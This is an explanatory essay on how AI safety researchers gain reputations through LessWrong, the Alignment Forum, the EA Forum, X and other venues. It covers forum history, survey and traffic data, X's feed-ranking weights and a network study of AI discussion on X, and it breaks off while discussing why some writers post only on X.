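# How AI safety researchers build reputations: from forums to X, Substack, arXiv and podcasts

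## How did people become known in AI safety before 2022?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its technical core is alignment, the problem of getting such systems to do what their makers intend. Much of the field developed outside universities. Until about 2022, a newcomer with no relevant degree and no job at a lab could become known by writing on a few online forums, where readers voted on each other's posts. Since then, the social network X, Substack newsletters, the paper archive arXiv, AI companies' research blogs, and podcasts have competed with the forums for the same writers.

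Reputation here means being known to the people who hire, fund, cite and collaborate, and for a long time there were few of them. When the Alignment Forum opened in 2018, its developers estimated that the whole field had 50 to 100 people, so a post with a few hundred readers could reach nearly everyone who mattered to a researcher's career. Being known does not make a person reliable, however. Daniel Filan, who runs the AI X-risk Research Podcast, quoted on the EA Forum a warning that funding, upvotes and podcast appearances are "fuzzy and often poor proxies for trustworthiness".

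### The venues

LessWrong is a community blog and forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI risk, founded in 2009. Anyone can register and write, and contributors range from hobbyists to staff of the leading AI companies. Most readers come for AI or for "rationality", the site's word for reasoning well. They vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score, called karma, affects what other readers see. Votes from users with more karma count for more. Users also write short, informal posts called quick takes.

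The Alignment Forum is a sister site for technical alignment research, run by the same team. Only approved members can post on it directly, and its readers are mostly researchers and people who hope to become researchers. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. According to its entry *Effective Altruism Forum*, the site launched in 2014, got a new codebase and a dedicated team in 2018, and has the support of the Centre for Effective Altruism. People in AI safety write there about careers, funding and policy, while others write about global health and animal welfare. Grantmakers also read it.

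X, called Twitter until 2023, is open to everybody. Researchers, journalists, investors and officials all use it, and ranking software picks the posts each of them sees first. Substack hosts email newsletters, so its writers reach subscribers directly, many of them outside the field. Academics and company researchers post preprints, which are papers released before or without peer review, on arXiv, where the readers are mainly other machine-learning researchers. Labs publish their own staff's findings on their blogs, which reach rival labs, reporters and possible recruits. Podcast hosts interview researchers at length for listeners who may never read a paper.

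In 2018, OpenAI and DeepMind had research blogs, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, had a personal one. The Alignment Forum's developers thought the field still lacked a place where the people in it could talk to each other.

### LessWrong empties and recovers

LessWrong had already lost its best writers once by then. The site grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began in 2006, and Yudkowsky's essays from that blog became LessWrong's first content. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote as Yvain, joined soon afterwards. At its peak the site had over 15,000 pageviews a day, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*. Around 2013, Yudkowsky began spending most of his writing time on fan fiction, and Alexander started his own blog, Slate Star Codex. By 2015, activity on LessWrong was a fraction of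 what it had been, according to the EA Forum's wiki entry on the site.

*LessWrong 2.0*, a post from late 2015, proposed either rebuilding the site or closing it to new writing, and leaned towards closing it. It quoted a user who had checked the list of top contributors and found only seven people with more than 100 karma from the previous 30 days. Just 58 karma was enough for a place in the top fifteen. Alexander, writing on Tumblr, compared the people who remained to "unquiet spirits" haunting a house that its founders had left.

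The post gave several reasons for the decline. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group Yudkowsky co-founded, now had money and publicity and no longer needed a forum to win supporters. Writers had covered the basics of rationality and were unsure what else belonged on the site. Authors also did better when they controlled their own branding. Outsiders could link to Alexander's one-man blog more safely than to LessWrong, which, according to the post, explained much of the mainstream attention he received.

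Users returned to the problem in late 2016, and some offered to publish their posts on both their own blogs and LessWrong. One participant warned that search engines would favour the LessWrong copy of a small blogger's post and treat the original as the duplicate, and that readers who expected everything good to turn up on LessWrong would stop checking the blog. Another blamed the site's taboo on politics for Alexander's departure. A former moderator described a user who abused the voting system by downvoting opponents in bulk through fake accounts. Moderators could ban the accounts but had no tool for reversing the votes.

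LessWrong's revival began when the community made a user called Vaniver "benevolent dictator for life", according to the site's entry *rationalist movement*. Vaniver authorised the developer Oliver Habryka to form a team, and the new site went into open beta on 20 September 2017. Ruben Bloom (2019) writes in *A brief history of LessWrong* that this was the first time the site had full-time developers instead of volunteers. Bloom adds that activity, which had declined steadily in 2015 and 2016, then recovered and held level.

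Users of the site still disagree about why writers and readers left. Some blame its norms of discussion. Others think that readers follow a few prolific and very good writers, and that losing two of them was enough to cause the decline. The recovery does not show which explanation is right, because the new team and software arrived at about the same time as a new book by Yudkowsky, which he posted there chapter by chapter.

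### From private conversation to public writing

In 2017, people learned alignment research by talking to the right people, chiefly those at MIRI and around Christiano. The LessWrong team later estimated that learning it from public writing alone was then practically impossible, or took more than 200 hours. The team wanted anyone to be able to learn the field's central ideas from clear explanations and open discussion. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) therefore listed helping new people start technical research as one of the site's main goals.

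The Agent Foundations Forum had served specialists since about 2015. Its replacement, the Alignment Forum, opened as a beta on 10 July 2018 and launched under its present name on 29 October, according to the EA Forum's entry on the site. The developers said that two decades earlier they might have worked on a conference or a journal instead, but they expected a forum to give faster and more thorough peer review.

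It is hard for one forum to be open to beginners and also host serious discussion among specialists. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, Raymond Arnold said that researchers had some needs "best met with a semi-private forum". The team therefore linked two sites. Membership of the Alignment Forum would grow slowly, and moderators at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley could invite people. Every post and comment on it also appeared automatically on LessWrong, where anybody could reply. Members could promote an outsider's post or comment to the Alignment Forum if they thought it was good, and from then on the outsider could earn separate alignment karma there.

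An unknown person therefore had a definite way to get noticed, which was to comment on a researcher's LessWrong post and hope that a member promoted the comment. LessWrong's voters and this small group of members shared the power to decide whose work reached an audience.

*Welcome & FAQ!*, published when the Alignment Forum was almost three years old, reported several hundred contributors, about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. Christiano posted *What Failure Looks Like*, one of his most influential essays, on the forum but not on his own blog. In 2020, Rohin Shah of DeepMind judged that the forum had raised the quality of the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 on a scale of ten.

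In *Forum participation as a research strategy*, Wei Dai (2019) recommended commenting as a way of doing research. Dai, an independent researcher, admitted to being somewhat embarrassed when people asked about the work, because most of it was replying to other people's posts. But Dai's best ideas had come from mailing lists and forums, along with "a certain amount of recognition".

Dai argued that reading in order to reply makes gaps in a person's background knowledge obvious, and that the wish to avoid asking a stupid question is a good reason to fill them. Someone who follows many discussions can combine half-formed ideas from several of them, which is how Dai came to updateless decision theory, an approach to rational choice that alignment researchers took up. Replying also gives people practice in judging what their colleagues already know, which makes new ideas easier to explain. Dai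 suggested that organisations pay people for useful commenting, or at least reward them with status, but knew of none that explicitly did so.

This is one person's experience, and Dai acknowledged that finding comments so easy to write might be unusual. Someone who replied on the forum agreed with the advice but limited its scope. In many fields, they wrote, ideas are plentiful, and the valuable work is the long, solitary effort of showing that one of them is viable, which nobody can do in the time it takes to write a comment. Alignment was different because it lacked ideas more than papers. If that is right, the case for forum commenting always depended on the state of the field, and it weakened as researchers got capable language models to run experiments on.

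### What people said had influenced them

The best numbers on how the forums affected careers come from two surveys by Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. Staff asked people what had helped them enter the field or become more effective in it, which is related to reputation but doesn't measure it.

For the first survey, Open Philanthropy questioned 217 people between September and November 2020. Most were involved or interested in "longtermist" work, which aims to benefit the far future and includes much of AI safety. The questionnaire covered 34 organisations, bodies of writing and meeting places. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* sorts the highest-scoring ones into tiers instead of publishing a full ranking. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours and Yudkowsky's writings were in the top tier. LessWrong was in the second, scoring high on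 some measures and lower on others.

Respondents gave organisations 60 to 70 percent of the credit, and discussion platforms and local groups together only 10 to 20 percent. On a measure that also counted direct contact with particular people, those people received about 30 percent, twice the share of all written works, so private conversation evidently still mattered. Only about 2 percent of respondents had first come across these ideas through a podcast.

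These results probably understate what LessWrong and the Alignment Forum did later. Rose thought that most of the influence in the data dated from 2015 to 2018, a period that covers LessWrong's worst years and ends just as the Alignment Forum opened. The relaunched LessWrong was also cheap relative to its impact. Open Philanthropy roughly estimated that one point of weighted impact cost $46 for LessWrong, $88 for 80,000 Hours, and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and the EA Forum together.

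The second survey, in 2023, had about 350 respondents. Staff asked about a long list of influences by name and then had each respondent choose their top four. Open Philanthropy rounded the counts to the nearest five.

| Influence | Times listed |
|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 125 |
| University groups | 90 |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 70 |
| Open Philanthropy | 60 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 45 |
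| LessWrong, apart from Yudkowsky | 40 |

Roughly one respondent in three listed 80,000 Hours. About one in eight listed Yudkowsky's writing, nearly the same share as listed the rest of LessWrong (about one in nine). Some people may have listed both, so the combined 85 mentions may come from fewer than 85 people.

Both surveys were by invitation, and Open Philanthropy mostly invited people whose work it already thought promising. Rose described the 2020 results as "primarily data about success stories". One of the funder's grantmakers, who had worked on grants to LessWrong's parent organisation, later said of both surveys that respondents "are selected for having been positively impacted". People put off by the forums would rarely have been invited. The surveys are also limited as evidence about reputation, because everyone in the sample had already become visible to a funder or its advisers.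 There is no comparison group of people who wrote just as much on LessWrong and stayed unknown.

### Turning points since 2022

- **June 2022:** Yudkowsky publishes *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* on LessWrong.
- **September 2022:** The EA Forum introduces agree and disagree votes, separate from karma.
- **November 2022:** The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, collapses. OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
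- **February 2023:** The EA Forum moves posts about the effective altruism community into a section of their own.
- **July 2023:** Twitter becomes X.
- **April 2025:** The AI Futures Project publishes its scenario *AI 2027* on a dedicated website.
- **May 2025:** The EA Forum's staff set out three cheaper ways to run the site.
- **End of 2025:** LessWrong's team reports the site's busiest year so far.

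## Have the forums lost readers and writers?

The EA Forum has fewer users than it had at the end of 2022, while LessWrong has more. The two sites ran on the same code until recently, and authors can publish the same post on both. The EA Forum therefore probably didn't shrink just because people tired of forums.

### The EA Forum's fall

The number of people who used the EA Forum while logged in fell 35 percent, from 5,509 in November 2022 to 3,561 in November 2024. These counts exclude people who read without logging in. A reader calculated the fall in the comments on Cheng (2025), *What are we doing about the EA Forum?*. In that post, Sarah Cheng, who took charge of the forum in August 2024, reported that usage had been falling since early 2023.

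Usage also peaked in November 2022, so measuring from that month makes the decline look largest. According to *CEA: still doing CEA things*, a 2023 discussion of the Centre for Effective Altruism's published figures, the forum had over 50 percent more users in September 2022 than in March. The philosopher William MacAskill had just published *What We Owe the Future*, a book about the interests of future people, with heavy publicity. Then FTX collapsed, and people came to the forum to argue about it. By the time of the 2023 discussion, the hours people spent on the site had fallen to roughly their April 2022 level. Cheng acknowledged in January 2025 that usage was still higher than in early 2022 and that the decline might be a correction, but thought there was enough other evidence to worry.

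Much of the lost activity had little to do with research. Comments fell fastest in early 2023, as the arguments over FTX and several other scandals died down. From about May they held roughly level, with bursts when a new controversy broke out. AI safety became the most common subject of posts in March 2023 and remained so for the rest of the year.

The decline ended in autumn 2024. In *EA Forum update (June 2025)*, Cheng called the figures for the first half of 2025 "pretty stable", and a commenter wrote that daily reading time had levelled off in mid-October 2024. In *CEA is growing again*, Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) report similar totals for 2024 and 2025. The number of people who logged in went from 11,318 to 11,419, and the number who read at least 20 posts and also wrote a post or comment went from 1,809 to 1,798.

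By then far fewer people were running the site. About eight people worked on its team in the first half of 2023, according to *Some quick responses to Nuño’s article about EA Forum stewardship*, Cheng's reply to a critic of how the Centre ran the forum. In January 2025, Cheng estimated that the forum took the equivalent of 3.5 full-time staff. The estimate was 2.5 in June 2025, at a cost of about $600,000 a year, and a bit over 1.5 in 2026. The cut was probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because the 2023 figure is a headcount and the later ones measure working time.

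The timing makes it hard to blame the decline on these cuts. Usage began to fall when the team was at its largest, and it steadied while the team was shrinking. Li and colleagues say that the Centre more than halved staff hours on the forum in 2025, the year user numbers stopped falling. The cuts may still do damage later. Cheng warned in June 2025 that spending less on the forum risked losing most of its value, and compared the danger with what had happened to the old LessWrong.

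In June, *EA Forum Update* (Etherington, 2026) described slow bug fixes, expensive hosting, trouble with bots that copy the site's pages, and less than one full-time engineer to maintain the site. The team had started to build a new codebase. It moved the home page and post pages first, which together with a few minor pages get a little over 80 percent of the traffic. It expected the rest to take 12 to 18 months. LessWrong had converted its own copy of the old code the year before, largely with AI-generated changes, so the sites no longer share software. In August, a user reported that the button for crossposting from the EA Forum to LessWrong had stopped working.

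The forum is also small. People spent about 240 hours a day on it in early 2025, an average of ten people at any given moment. In the comments on the June update, users disagreed about what that time was worth. One calculated that the site cost about $6 per hour of use and doubted that readers would pay that much. Another replied that what matters is how much the reading improves people's work, and valued their own hours on the forum at $400 each, guessing that the reading had made them at least 20 percent more useful to the world.

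### Why the EA Forum lost users

Cheng's January 2025 post drew a long discussion of why forum usage had fallen. The explanation best supported by the data is that 2022 was an abnormal year, when a famous book and then a famous bankruptcy brought in people who did not stay. This accounts well for the drop in early 2023 but less well for the continued decline in 2024, more than a year after the news had faded. One commenter thought the bankruptcy had done lasting damage to effective altruism as a whole, and pointed out that EA Funds, which collects donations for charities and grants, showed the same steady decline.

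If interest in the whole movement was falling, its other activities should have shrunk too, and some did. Applications to EA Global, the movement's main conference series, fell 42 percent, from 5,988 in 2022 to 3,460 in 2024. The reader who made this comparison took it as evidence that the cause lay outside the forum. Cheng was less sure. The events team depended on funding to grow, and Cheng believed it had deliberately spent less once money became scarce, whereas the forum had almost always had one person looking after content. Cheng also believed, without being certain, that traffic to 80,000 Hours was still rising. That charity links directly to forum posts, so some of its growth should have reached the forum.

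Another commenter tried to reconcile these facts by arguing that committed members of the movement make up most of the forum's audience, so forum usage should be the most sensitive to the movement's size, 80,000 Hours the least, and conferences in between. This is sensible, but it doesn't quite fit the figures, because conference applications fell further than forum users did.

In 2025 the forum did not recover along with the conferences. EA Global had 28 percent more attendees than in 2024, according to Li and colleagues, while the number of people who logged in to the forum rose by 1 percent. The Centre worked hard to increase conference attendance that year, sending more email to possible attendees and moving its East Coast event to New York, while it cut back on the forum. The movement's general mood probably explains a good part of the fall in forum use up to 2024, but it can't be the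 whole explanation for what came after.

Money may have had a less direct effect. One participant suggested that when funding was plentiful, people had more reason to write up new projects, because somebody might fund them. Critics of the movement also had more reason to write just after the FTX collapse, when reform looked possible. Both reasons had weakened by 2024.

The evidence for competition from other platforms is much weaker. One commenter wondered whether Substack had drawn good writing away from the forum. Cheng found the effect hard to judge, because some authors crosspost their newsletters and a few get more response on the forum than on Substack. A commenter who had started a newsletter six months earlier suspected that newsletter writers have an extra reason to post on the forum, because they want to gain subscribers. Others described changes in their own habits. One used to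 enjoy the chance that an expert might answer a half-formed comment, but felt that organisations now posted announcements and replied only while these were on the front page. This person had moved to Slack, Discord and Twitter for conversation and mainly used the forum as a searchable archive. These accounts are believable, but nobody in the discussion had figures for how many users had done the same.

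Several people said the forum was unpleasant or intimidating to write on. They complained of an academic tone, very high standards, and too few new ideas. One felt "a lot more comfortable posting on LessWrong", because there was less moral outrage there. Another person defended the forum's seriousness, citing two Discord servers and a Facebook group whose first members left after casual posting took over.

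Better software did little to increase usage. Cheng, who had joined as an engineer, long assumed that outside events decided almost all of it. The team made the site much faster, but its figures improved less than expected. Recorded narration of posts did help. Cheng estimated that it added very roughly eight hours of use a day, which is about 3 percent of the 240 hours that people later spent there daily. Cheng left for 80,000 Hours in mid-2026 and expressed surprise in a farewell message at how little the technical work seemed to achieve. Even changes that seemed certain to work had failed, such as varying how quickly posts on the front page were replaced depending on how often a person visited.

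By January 2025, Cheng thought the main obstacle was the quality of the writing and the atmosphere, and wanted the team to spend its time finding and encouraging good authors. The Centre's strategy was to grow its programmes instead, and Cheng expressed mixed feelings about that in a farewell message. Controversy brought in the most readers but produced the worst comment sections, so a smaller, healthier forum seemed better than a bigger one that resembled the rest of the internet. A scandal can raise a month's usage figures without helping the reputation of any researcher who has a technical result to show.

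### LessWrong's growth

In 2023, LessWrong had too many newcomers while the EA Forum was losing users. According to *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, many people were joining LessWrong mainly to discuss AI, with no particular attachment to the site's standards of argument, and the team expected to moderate more strictly. Public interest in AI probably explains much of the difference between the two sites, but it can't explain all of it, because AI safety was also the leading topic on the EA Forum that year.

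In a typical week in late 2024, LessWrong had about 40,000 visitors who were not logged in and 4,000 who were. About 400 people posted between 1,000 and 2,000 comments. That is roughly one in a hundred visitors, which matches an old rule of thumb for websites, and about one in ten logged-in users.

Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong, reported almost twice as many users in 2025 as in earlier years, and around 65 percent more sessions and page views. These figures come from Google Analytics, and Lightcone warned in a footnote that AI agents now visit websites in large numbers and distort such statistics. It guessed that the real increase was about half as large as it looked.

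Lightcone's yearly totals for LessWrong suggest even slower growth. In its donation appeal at the end of 2024, Lightcone reported around 3 million users and 20 million views a year. In its December 2025 appeal, it reported 4.2 million users and 22 million views.

| Basis for the comparison | Growth in users | Growth in views |
|---|---|---|
| Google Analytics, 2025 against 2024 | almost 100% | about 65% |
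| The same, halved to allow for AI agents | almost 50% | about 33% |
| Yearly totals in the two appeals | 40% | 10% |

The bottom row is rough, because the older totals are round numbers and may cover a different twelve months. The 4.2 million probably includes some AI agents. LessWrong grew by all three calculations, but the one that shows its readership doubling is the least reliable.

Chatbots sent some of the new visitors. Lightcone Infrastructure says that language models direct hundreds to thousands of people to the site every day, recommending it as one of the best places to talk about AI. A thousand a day would make 365,000 in a year if nobody came twice, nearly a third of the 1.2 million users that separate the two yearly totals. These visitors are people rather than AI agents, and many seem to arrive with something to publish. In *Raemon's Shortform*, a thread by a LessWrong team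 member, users tested several chatbots to see where the newcomers were coming from. One commenter was surprised by the mention of 10 to 20 such submissions a day, which would be 300 to 600 a month.

New submissions of all kinds to LessWrong more than tripled in 2025. Many were AI-written text that broke the site's rules, and moderators rejected them before readers saw them, so the increase mostly reflects the moderators' workload and is weak evidence that the site is thriving. The EA Forum began labelling AI-written posts automatically in July 2026.

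For 2026 there are only outside estimates. Similarweb (2026), a company that estimates web traffic, ranked LessWrong 38,129th among the world's websites in January and 33,916th by April. This modest improvement gives no sign of a collapse after the record year. But a rank depends on how other websites are doing and can't be converted into a number of readers.

More visits to LessWrong also don't necessarily mean more readers for new work, because most of the site's traffic goes to posts more than a year old. An established author therefore keeps gaining readers for an essay from 2021, while a newcomer competes for the traffic that goes to new posts. The published totals don't show whether traffic to new posts has grown.

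### Fewer readers, a smaller share, or absent authors

People who say that AI safety has moved away from the forums may mean that fewer people read them, that the forums reach a smaller share of the people who read about AI safety, or that the field's best-known authors now post elsewhere. Any of these can be true without the others.

Taken together, the two forums have probably not lost readers. The EA Forum has lost users since its 2022 peak, but LessWrong, which is much larger, had gained them by the end of 2025. LessWrong had around 3 million users a year when about 11,000 people were logging in to the EA Forum, though these numbers exaggerate the gap because only the LessWrong figure includes people who never log in. Time spent is a fairer comparison. Lightcone's 2024 total for LessWrong of 12 million minutes a year comes to about 550 hours a day, a little over twice the EA Forum's 240.

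The forums can gain readers while their share of the audience falls. Suppose that 10,000 people follow writing on AI safety and 8,000 of them read a forum. A few years later, 50,000 people follow it and 12,000 read a forum. The forums have 50 percent more readers, but their share has dropped from 80 percent to 24 percent. An author who publishes only there can reach more people than before but misses about three quarters of the audience. A forum can also lose readers and keep its share, if interest in the subject falls just as fast.

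Something like the first case has probably happened, but nobody can put a percentage on it. That would require counting everyone who reads about AI safety, and the available figures can't be added together to get that total. Counts of X followers, newsletter subscribers and podcast downloads measure different things, and the same person may appear in all of them.

The website for the *AI 2027* scenario had about 5 million users and 10 million page views in 2025, according to Lightcone Infrastructure, which built it for the AI Futures Project. That was more users than LessWrong had that year, though LessWrong had twice as many page views. Most of the site's visitors were presumably not following alignment research, so they count as part of the audience only under a generous definition. One donor quoted by Lightcone, who credits LessWrong with much of their own education in the subject, expected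 its role to diminish because AI has become a popular topic and people now have many other places to discuss it.

Traffic figures can't show whether the best-known authors have left, because a site can gain readers while losing its most admired writers. LessWrong's list of top-scoring posts provides some evidence. Of seven posts from the first four months of 2026 that scored between 230 and 252 points, three were links to the authors' own newsletters. Those authors still shared their work on LessWrong, so it would be wrong to count them as departures, although their posts don't prove that nothing has changed.

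A proper test of whether writers have left the forums would take a list of authors, say the fifty whose AI posts scored highest on LessWrong in 2021, and record where each of them first published every piece since then. This would be tedious but possible, because forum posts and most newsletters and preprints are dated. The list has to predate the supposed shift, because a later one would include people who became famous on Substack or X and never had a forum audience.

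Some critics think writers are moving the other way, from their own blogs to LessWrong. Lightcone quotes one who argued that LessWrong's volume was no achievement if it came from people who would otherwise have kept up their own blogs, which the critic considered more visible and better for the quality of debate. The same list of authors would also settle this question.

Very few people can change the output of a site like LessWrong. In November 2025, during a writing residency run by Lightcone, the number of posts on the site rose from 477 to 749 in a month. According to *Metric haven quick stats on how Inkhaven impacted LessWrong*, 24 writers accounted for the increase.

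## What does posting on X do for a researcher?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is now much more active on X than on LessWrong, and other writers popular with LessWrong users also post things on X that never appear on the forum. On X they can reach people who would never open a forum, including journalists, officials, investors and machine-learning researchers who don't work on safety. Forum readers have mostly chosen the subject and know its vocabulary, while a post about alignment on X may appear among unrelated posts and be seen by someone who doesn't know the term.

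Famous people are also easier to reach on X. In July 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Adler replied in a thread started by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Elon Musk, who owns X, and the investor Paul Graham had also joined in. The marketing news site PPC Land quoted Adler's comment along with theirs in *X drops year old link penalty Musk tells Zuckerberg on platform* (2026). His comment therefore reached a reporter, though Musk, Zuckerberg and Graham may not have read it.

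### How a post reaches people

An author's followers are likely to be the first to see a new post. If one of them reposts it or replies to it, it can also appear in the feeds of that person's followers. But followers may not see everything an author posts. X opens by default on a feed called For You, where software selects and orders the posts, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

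X (2026) explained how For You finds and filters posts in notes released with the feed's code in May. Each time someone loads the feed, the software gathers recent posts from accounts they follow. It also searches the rest of X for posts similar to those they have liked, replied to or shared. To find these, a model turns the person's history and each post into lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose lists most closely match the person's. The software then removes duplicates, posts the person has already seen, and posts from accounts they have blocked or muted.

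A second model, adapted from the language model Grok, estimates how likely this particular reader is to take each of a range of actions, such as liking the post, replying to it or reporting it. Each action has a weight, and the post's score is a sum:

score = (weight of action 1 × its probability) + (weight of action 2 × its probability) + …

X published the weights on 13 August. Antipov (2026) lists the main ones in a Russian article, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"). The table applies some of them, with invented probabilities, to an imaginary reader who comes across a researcher's post about a new paper.

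| Possible action | Weight | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking the post | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 |
| Replying | 5 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Reposting | 1 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Copying the post's link to pass it on | 20 | 0.5% | 0.100 |
| Opening the link to the paper | 0.2 | 10% | 0.020 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| **Score** | | | **0.144** |

In this example, a 1-in-200 chance that the reader passes the post on adds twice as much to the score as a 1-in-10 chance of a like. A 1-in-500 chance of "not interested" cancels more than a third of the gains. If the reader doesn't follow the author, X multiplies the score by 0.75, which lowers it to 0.108. X also lowers the scores of an author's second and third posts in the same feed, so a researcher who publishes several posts at once competes with themselves.

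X gives a report a weight of −234, which it applies to the estimated chance that a given reader will report the post. On average, that chance is more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like. X clarified this the day after some users wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov explains that coordinated reports from people who opened a post through a group chat link should also have much less effect than reports from people who found it in their feed. The old LessWrong had no comparable defence against bulk downvoting.

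X keeps changing how it ranks posts. In July it began to favour posts by "mutuals", accounts that follow each other (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). Musk announced two more changes in October (Tom's Guide, *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*). The most recent account, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, is by Peter Mick, an X user who reads each code release with the help of the chatbot Claude. He found that in the version of early December 2026, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had gone to −55.72, while a likely reply from a mutual counted for 20. This is one outsider's reading of a large body of code, but if it is right, a researcher's posts have a big advantage in the feeds of colleagues who follow the researcher back.

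The software in the same release can place a new post from a small account at about the sixteenth position in strangers' feeds, to test how they respond. In August the limit for these trials was 1,000 followers. Mick says it was 50,000 in December, which would cover most researchers, and that each trial lasts for two hours or 200 views.

A newcomer who wants to reach strangers on X has to write original posts, because For You doesn't show people replies or reposts by accounts they don't follow. An unknown person could get noticed on LessWrong by commenting under a researcher's post, but even a good reply on X reaches strangers only if they open the conversation. X may also label a reply as spam for 30 days if it arrives seconds after the post and comes from someone the author hadn't mentioned.

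X's For You feed also drops every post after 48 hours, while most of LessWrong's traffic goes to posts more than a year old. A researcher who wants people to find an argument next year therefore needs to publish it elsewhere and use X to announce it.

The published code isn't enough to predict how a particular post will do. Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research cautioned in the institute's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that an earlier release was less transparent than it seemed, because a trained model now selects the posts. The August release added the weights, which show how much X values a reply but not whose posts the model predicts a given reader will reply to.

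### Links to papers and essays

Announcing work on X is useful only if people can get from the post to the work. For years, many users put links in the first reply rather than in the post because they believed X showed posts with links to fewer people. Musk acknowledged in 2024 that posts with links got less reach. But in April 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, dismissed talk of a penalty as "Fake news", according to Roboin's *X says link deboosting is a myth* (2026). In the July thread that Adler joined, Musk wrote that X hadn't penalised links for over a year.

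Posts with links can do badly even without a rule against them. Bier attributed this to people opening the link and forgetting to come back to like the post or reply to it. A model that learns from likes and replies will then predict few of them for posts with links and show those posts to fewer people. PPC Land found no rule against links in the code that X released in January 2026, but reported that posts with links got 94 percent fewer views than comparable posts without them. Adler also wrote in the thread that the indirect pressures "might still exist".

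PPC Land blamed the gap partly on the model not counting clicks on outside links. In August the model did count them, with a weight of 0.2. That is less than half the weight of a like and a twenty-fifth that of a reply, so a post that sends many readers to a paper but starts no conversation still scores poorly. The December code also contains a 70 percent cut for strangers' posts that attract far more link clicks than usual, though Mick says X has not switched it on.

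News publishers have the same problem. *Analysis confirms links reduce engagement for news publishers on X/Twitter* (Owen, 2026) examined thousands of posts by 18 publishers and found that posts with links got much less engagement. The New York Times, with 53 million followers, got far less engagement than an account with 866,000 followers that posted news without links. Some of this shortfall would not matter to a researcher. An author wants people to open the paper and spend an hour reading it, but a reader who does so and never goes back to like the post does not count as engagement in these statistics.

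The safest approach is probably to put the main finding in the post, so that people can respond without leaving X, and to add a link to the paper for those who want the details. This attention may or may not bring the paper more citations later.

### A map of the people who discuss AI on X

In November 2025, Matt Brooks and Niki Dupuis published a study of how people talk about AI on social media. In his part, Brooks tried to identify which X accounts influence others in the discussion. Follower counts wouldn't show this, since most of a popular account's followers may know nothing about AI.

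Brooks began with about 50 hand-picked accounts that seemed firmly focused on good discussion of AI, then looked at whom those accounts followed, whom the next set followed, and so on. An AI model read up to 1,000 recent posts from each account and scored their relevance to AI, to keep the network from filling up with people who were simply famous. Brooks moved organisations to a separate list and removed anyone with more than 300,000 followers. The remaining accounts received an authority score similar to PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages.

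In such a system, an account gains authority when accounts with authority follow it. Because each score depends on other scores, they are all recalculated in rounds until they stop changing. In an example with three accounts, Ana follows Ben and Chen, Ben follows only Chen, and Chen follows only Ana. Each starts with a third of the total authority. In every round, each account divides all its authority equally among the accounts it follows.

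| Account | Followers | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Chen | 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Ana and Ben have one follower each, but Ana's score is twice Ben's. Ana's follower is Chen, who has a lot of authority and gives all of it to Ana. Ben's follower is Ana, who splits her authority between two people. The standard formula also gives every account a small fixed amount so that no score falls to zero.

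This score is closer to reputation than a follower count is, because it depends on who is paying attention. But it only measures standing within the network Brooks built from 50 personally chosen seed accounts. An academic with thousands of followers in a community that those accounts ignore would score low or be missing. Different seeds could produce a different ranking, and the study includes no second set for comparison.

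Brooks excluded the biggest accounts because they were too popular to reveal much about a specialised network. That is reasonable for finding lesser-known experts, but the ranking therefore can't show how much of the field's attention goes to a few celebrities. If Brooks removed those accounts before calculating the scores, the people they follow lost authority too. In the example, removing Chen would leave Ana with no followers.

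To study opinions, Brooks collected about 400,000 posts from the top 740 or so accounts, all posted since March 2023. An AI model summarised each person's views, and Brooks grouped the summaries into five clusters. People in the "pragmatic safety establishment" expect very powerful AI within five to ten years and think that good engineering and institutions can make it safe. The "high P(doom)ers", from the slang for a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, expect superintelligence to kill everyone by default and want an international moratorium. "Frontier capability maximizers" want to build more powerful systems as fast as possible and fix safety problems along the way. "Open source democratizers" are more afraid of a few closed labs controlling the technology. "Paradigm skeptics" doubt that current language models will lead to human-level AI and care more about the harm these models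 do now.

All five groups turned up in a network that started from a few dozen hand-picked accounts. An alignment researcher on X is therefore posting where people who think the concern about AI risk is mistaken, and people who are building the systems, can see it. LessWrong has dissenters too, but its readers mostly share an interest in the risk.

The clusters are much less reliable than the follower data. A model wrote the summaries and guessed each person's employer, AI timeline and estimate of the chance of doom. Nobody asked the account holders whether they agreed with their labels. Models can also misread sarcasm. Dupuis used GPT-5 to compare posts about AI on two other networks, Bluesky and Truth Social, and found that it sometimes took a joke to mean the opposite of what its author intended. A reader noticed that the text of Dupuis's part gave a figure for "very negative" views on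 Bluesky that the graph gave for "somewhat negative" ones. A reply in the comments called the work "fairly low-effort and exploratory". The work is good enough to show that these camps exist on X, but not how large each one is.

### Why Yudkowsky and others write there

A LessWrong user asked why so much writing by people close to the site appears only on X, and named Yudkowsky as the most obvious case. The user didn't want an X account, so they read the posts through Nitter, which displays them without one. Then another popular writer restricted their account to approved followers, and the user could no longer read that writer's posts through Nitter.

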